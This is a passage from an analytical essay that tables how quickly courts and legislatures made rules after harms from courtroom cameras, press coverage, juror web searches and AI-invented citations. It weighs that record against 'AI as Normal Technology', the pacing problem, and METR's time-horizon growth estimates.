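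Opposing lawyers, who exposed the fake cases in *Mata*, may not always be reliable checkers either. In June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

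## How long each response took, and whether the pattern holds for AI

Judges, legislatures and bar associations have taken between three months and twelve years to write a general rule after the first documented harm. In one instance, involving jurors and AI, a court acted before anyone had reported harm.

| Technology | First documented harm | First general rule | Response lag | Has anyone tested the rule? |
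|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom cameras, US | Hauptmann trial, 1935 | Bar association ban, 1937 | 2 years | Yes, in Florida in 1977–78. Participants reported little disruption, and most states later dropped the ban |
| Newspapers, US | Sheppard trial, 1954 | Supreme Court's list of judges' duties, 1966 | 12 years | Partly. In experiments, instructions often failed and delay had mixed results |
| Televised confession, US | Rideau broadcasts, 1961 | Supreme Court ruling, 1963 | 2 years | No |
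| Juror web searches, New South Wales | Overturned convictions and an abandoned trial, 2003–04 | Criminal offence, 2004 | 1 year at most | No. Prosecutors had not used it by 2013 |
| Juror web searches, US federal courts | Colorado verdict thrown out, 2003 | Model instruction, 2009 | 6 years | Only surveys, with no comparison group |
| Juror web searches, England | *Karakaya* appeal, 2005 | Criminal offence, 2015 | 10 years | No |
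| Old articles online, England | Order to Mail Online, 2012 | None | 14 years so far | No rule to test |
| AI-invented citations, US | *Mata* filing, March 2023 | One Texas judge's order, May 2023 | 3 months | No |
| Jurors using chatbots, US | Boles trial in Georgia, June 2026 | New Mexico instruction, October 2025 | None: the rule came 7 months earlier | No |

New York's end to compulsory sequestration has no row because the legislature was relaxing an old rule, and no new technology prompted it.

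### Dates that could be different

The twelve-year lag for newspapers runs from the 1954 trial that led to the 1966 ruling. Starting from the Hauptmann trial of 1935 would make the lag 31 years. One could also start in 1807, when Chief Justice Marshall struggled to find a jury for Aaron Burr, but nobody documented harm to that trial.

For web searches, the choice of dates can reverse the comparison between countries. By the table's dates, American federal courts took six years to respond and England took ten. But England comes out ahead if we count its judges' model direction, which existed by 2010. The American response time could be as short as nine months, measured from the Florida mistrial of March 2009, or as long as ten years, measured from the earliest challenged verdicts that Reuters counted, in 1999.

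Filming probably did not harm the Hauptmann trial, since the New Jersey court rejected that argument on appeal. If it did no harm, the bar association was responding to a fear, and there is no lag to measure. The three-month figure for invented citations understates the lag, because Judge Starr's order bound only the lawyers in one courtroom. Florida's statewide duty to check citations will have taken more than three years.

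The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Conduct of jurors* (2025) records that on 31 October 2025 the court approved the ban on jurors using AI, for civil cases pending or filed on or after 31 December. Other jurors may have consulted chatbots before then without anyone noticing. If the count starts at ChatGPT's release in November 2022 instead, the committee's proposal came after 27 months, the court's approval after 35, and the rule took effect after 37.

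Responses did not become steadily faster under most ways of dating them. The American bar took about two years to ban cameras in the 1930s, and Parliament took ten to ban juror research in the 2000s and 2010s. Speed seems to depend more on whether a judge or a legislature writes the rule than on the period, although the New South Wales parliament acted within about a year.

### What the responses have in common, and how they differ

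Courts and legislatures have mostly extended tools they already had. New Mexico added AI to a paragraph that already banned Google, Wikipedia and social networks. The final wording is nearly identical to the proposal, including its confusing list. Extending an old rule is quick and easy, but the new rule keeps any weakness of the old one, and nobody had shown that the ban on Google worked before the court added ChatGPT to it.

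Most of the rules followed a public failure, such as an overturned conviction, an abandoned trial or a brief full of fake cases. New Mexico's committee acted without a public failure involving jurors, and it did not explain the timing in its published proposal.

Official tests are rare. Florida ran a pilot with cameras and New York studied what happened when deliberating juries went home, and both states then relaxed their rules permanently. These tests were possible because the states could permit something they had forbidden and observe the results in their own courts, which judges can't do with juror research.

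Both of those rules also had opponents with money at stake. Television stations petitioned the Florida court, and New York was paying to guard and house jurors. Few people lobby for a juror's freedom to look up a defendant, and the rules against it have only become stricter. In England, media organisations did have a stake in the 2014 plan for online archives, and their objections helped defeat it before anyone could try it. On this record, a rule is most likely to be tested when it works against an organised group's interests.

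The rules also bind different people. After *Sheppard*, the Supreme Court instructed trial judges. Canon 35 kept out photographers and broadcasters, England punishes publishers as well as jurors, and the rules on invented citations apply to lawyers. None of the rules in the table binds an AI company.

### Reasons to expect institutions to adapt

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that society will have time to adjust to AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea of an autonomous superintelligence. They add that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

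Their argument depends on separating three stages: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the diffusion, or spread, of those products. A slide presentation by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, uses software as an example. Large language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Diffusion begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps, and ends with people adapting to extremely personalised software. Each stage has its own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in safety-critical fields, diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators limit its speed. A benchmark score measures progress in the method but is a poor measure of how useful the products are.

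If they are right, a court or hospital has much longer to prepare than the pace of new models suggests. Recent court responses give them some support. Judge Starr acted within three months. New Mexico amended its jury instruction in 2011, again eleven years later in 2022, and only three years after that to address AI. KANW (2026), an Albuquerque radio station, reported that a state committee on AI and the courts will make recommendations every year. Among other reasons, committee members cited a lawyer whom the state's Supreme Court held in contempt for an AI-written brief with invented witnesses and testimony.

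Some institutions may not need a new rule. The English offence of juror research seems to cover chatbots already, and Judge Castel punished the lawyers in *Mata* under a rule that long predates ChatGPT. Measuring response lag only by new rules makes a court that sensibly relies on an old one look as if it had done nothing.

The argument about diffusion fits how courts use AI better than how jurors do. New York's court system can limit its judges to approved programs, but it doesn't control which programs jurors have on their phones, and by 2026 half of Americans had used a chatbot. A review in Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not rule out laws on harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and deepfakes.

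The short lags for AI are also hard to trust because the average leaves out responses that are still under way. ChatGPT is only four years old, so nobody could yet have observed a ten-year response to it. For example, the 2020 federal model instruction does not name any chatbot, and in June 2026 the English Court of Appeal left it to others to write rules for witnesses who rehearse with AI.

Nor does a fast response have to be a good one, as the long-unused offence in New South Wales shows.

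### The pacing problem and the forecasters

The opposite worry is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, an American law professor, and two co-editors used the phrase in the title of a 2011 book. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, had described one cause in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on it and changing it is expensive.

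The English dispute over online archives fits this description. In 1981 an old article was hard to find and nobody needed a rule about it, but by 2014 publishers had large archives online and strong reasons to defend them. Canon 35 does not fit. The bar association banned cameras quickly, on very little evidence, and the ban remained in most states for about forty years, so acting early can also entrench a mistaken guess.

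Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, argued in 2007 that it is too simple to say that law lags behind technology. A new technology may require a new rule, make it unclear how an old rule applies, or make an existing rule too broad, too narrow or pointless. Jury cases provide examples of most of these problems. The instruction "You should not go on the Internet" was too broad, and a Seattle judge's warning about tweeting was too narrow to cover a blogger. Nobody knows yet whether a chatbot's answer to one person counts as publishing to a section of the public. Each problem needs a different remedy, and writing rules faster would not solve all of them.

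Law professor Loza de Siles (2025), in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence upon the Judiciary*, a study for the American Judicature Society, found that the United States was governing AI slowly and piecemeal. States and territories had considered 1,028 AI bills between the start of 2024 and 8 October 2025, but no bill in Congress dealt specifically with AI in the courts. The U.S. Supreme Court had issued no guidance on AI, though Chief Justice John Roberts had devoted part of his 2023 annual report to the subject, urging caution and humility. Loza de Siles also found that courts did not fully know how much their judges and staff were exposed to AI.

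The pacing problem would become much worse if forecasters who expect very rapid progress are right. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

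They changed their minds mainly because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

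The forecasters have also overestimated the speed of AI progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their 2025 scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. That is a reason to expect their new date to slip. Even if it slips by several years, the change would still arrive sooner than a response that took as long as Parliament's.

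### What 7.5 doublings would mean

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate, time horizons would double 7.5 times over New Mexico's 27 months, growing about 180-fold.

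The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. In January METR (2026) gave the long-run trend as one doubling every six to seven months. The table compares the two rates, using seven months for the slower one:

| From ChatGPT's release to | Months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's proposal | 27 | 180 times | 14 times |
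| The court's approval | 35 | 840 times | 32 times |
| The rule taking effect | 37 | 1,240 times | 39 times |

The faster rate describes recent progress, so it is more relevant to the next 27 months than to the previous 27. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers. Multiplying that by 180 gives nearly 4,900 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. METR warns against speculating about horizons of months or years. Its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve working with other people.

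Growth was less than 180-fold in the 27 months that actually passed before New Mexico's proposal. METR put GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first ChatGPT, at about 36 seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, at about 50 minutes. That is roughly an 80-fold increase, or a little over six doublings.

Those doublings were not equal steps either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nearly four of the six doublings between the first ChatGPT and New Mexico's proposal fall in the 2-to-30-minute range.

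The estimated doubling time is more robust than the estimated time horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how METR's analysis treats the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

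AI performs much worse on real work than METR's time horizons suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily job.

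Progress is also harder to measure when answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. But METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of AI ability had accelerated since 2024 but cautioned that progress on tasks whose answers are hard to verify might not have sped up as much.

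A time horizon is the wrong measure for jurors' use of AI, because a chatbot can give a juror a false account of joint enterprise in seconds, and a model with a longer horizon won't necessarily give a more accurate one. In the Princeton experiment with free ChatGPT models, GPT-5.1 invented more citations than some older models. New Mexico's jury instruction bans using AI to research a case regardless of what the AI can do, so better models won't make it obsolete.

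Doublings matter much more for rules that assume AI has particular limits. A duty to check AI-written filings works only while the person checking can spot the errors. A company that tests a model for dangerous abilities before release can't rely on the result for a much stronger model. If an institution needs 27 months to revise such a rule, the systems it was written for could be out of use for most of the time it is in force.

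### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Courts could reasonably learn from failures because they can usually retry a case. Sheppard got a second jury, and so did the defendant whose trial Theodora Dallas ended. Even so, Sheppard spent nearly ten years in prison first, and a victim of torture had to testify twice. But some AI harms have no equivalent of a retrial. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded, and no one can reverse a death. Waiting for a documented harm before writing a rule, as most of the courts and legislatures in the table did, is a much worse policy when the first harm could be permanent.

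Courts are also slow by design, because judges decide only the cases people bring to them and value consistency with earlier decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Sheppard's case in 1956 and ruled on his treatment only after he had brought a new case in a lower court. A regulator can act without waiting for a case, so other institutions may respond to AI faster than the lags in the table suggest.

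In other ways courts have an easier job than most institutions. A judge can stop a trial the same day, take jurors' phones or send a juror to prison. Everyone who must follow the rule is also in one building for part of the day. No regulator has that much control over the people who use AI, many of whom live in other countries. Even judges lost most of their control when the problem was a foreign website.

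AI can also affect the people who write and apply the rules. Newspapers could pressure Judge Blythin, but they did not draft his orders. In the Georgia case that led to a prosecutor's suspension, the false citations got into a court order that denied a murder defendant a new trial, according to Reuters' *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026). Experts who advise courts can make the same mistake. One self-described AI expert submitted a declaration with invented citations, according to the National Law Review. Loza de Siles warns that people who work with AI often do not realise how it affects their reasoning. A committee that drafts its AI policy with a chatbot's help might not notice what the chatbot left out. AI could also help such committees by checking drafts or tracking new products, but none of the cases in the table tested that.

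Nine cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. The Hauptmann trial contributed to both the camera ban and the complaints before *Sheppard*, and judges in different countries faced jurors searching online at about the same time because the web reached them all. The sample also leaves out harms that nobody noticed, since they have no start date for measuring a lag. The eight completed responses took about four years on average, counting New Mexico's early rule as a negative lag. Moving the start of the newspaper case from 1954 to 1935 raises that average to more than six.
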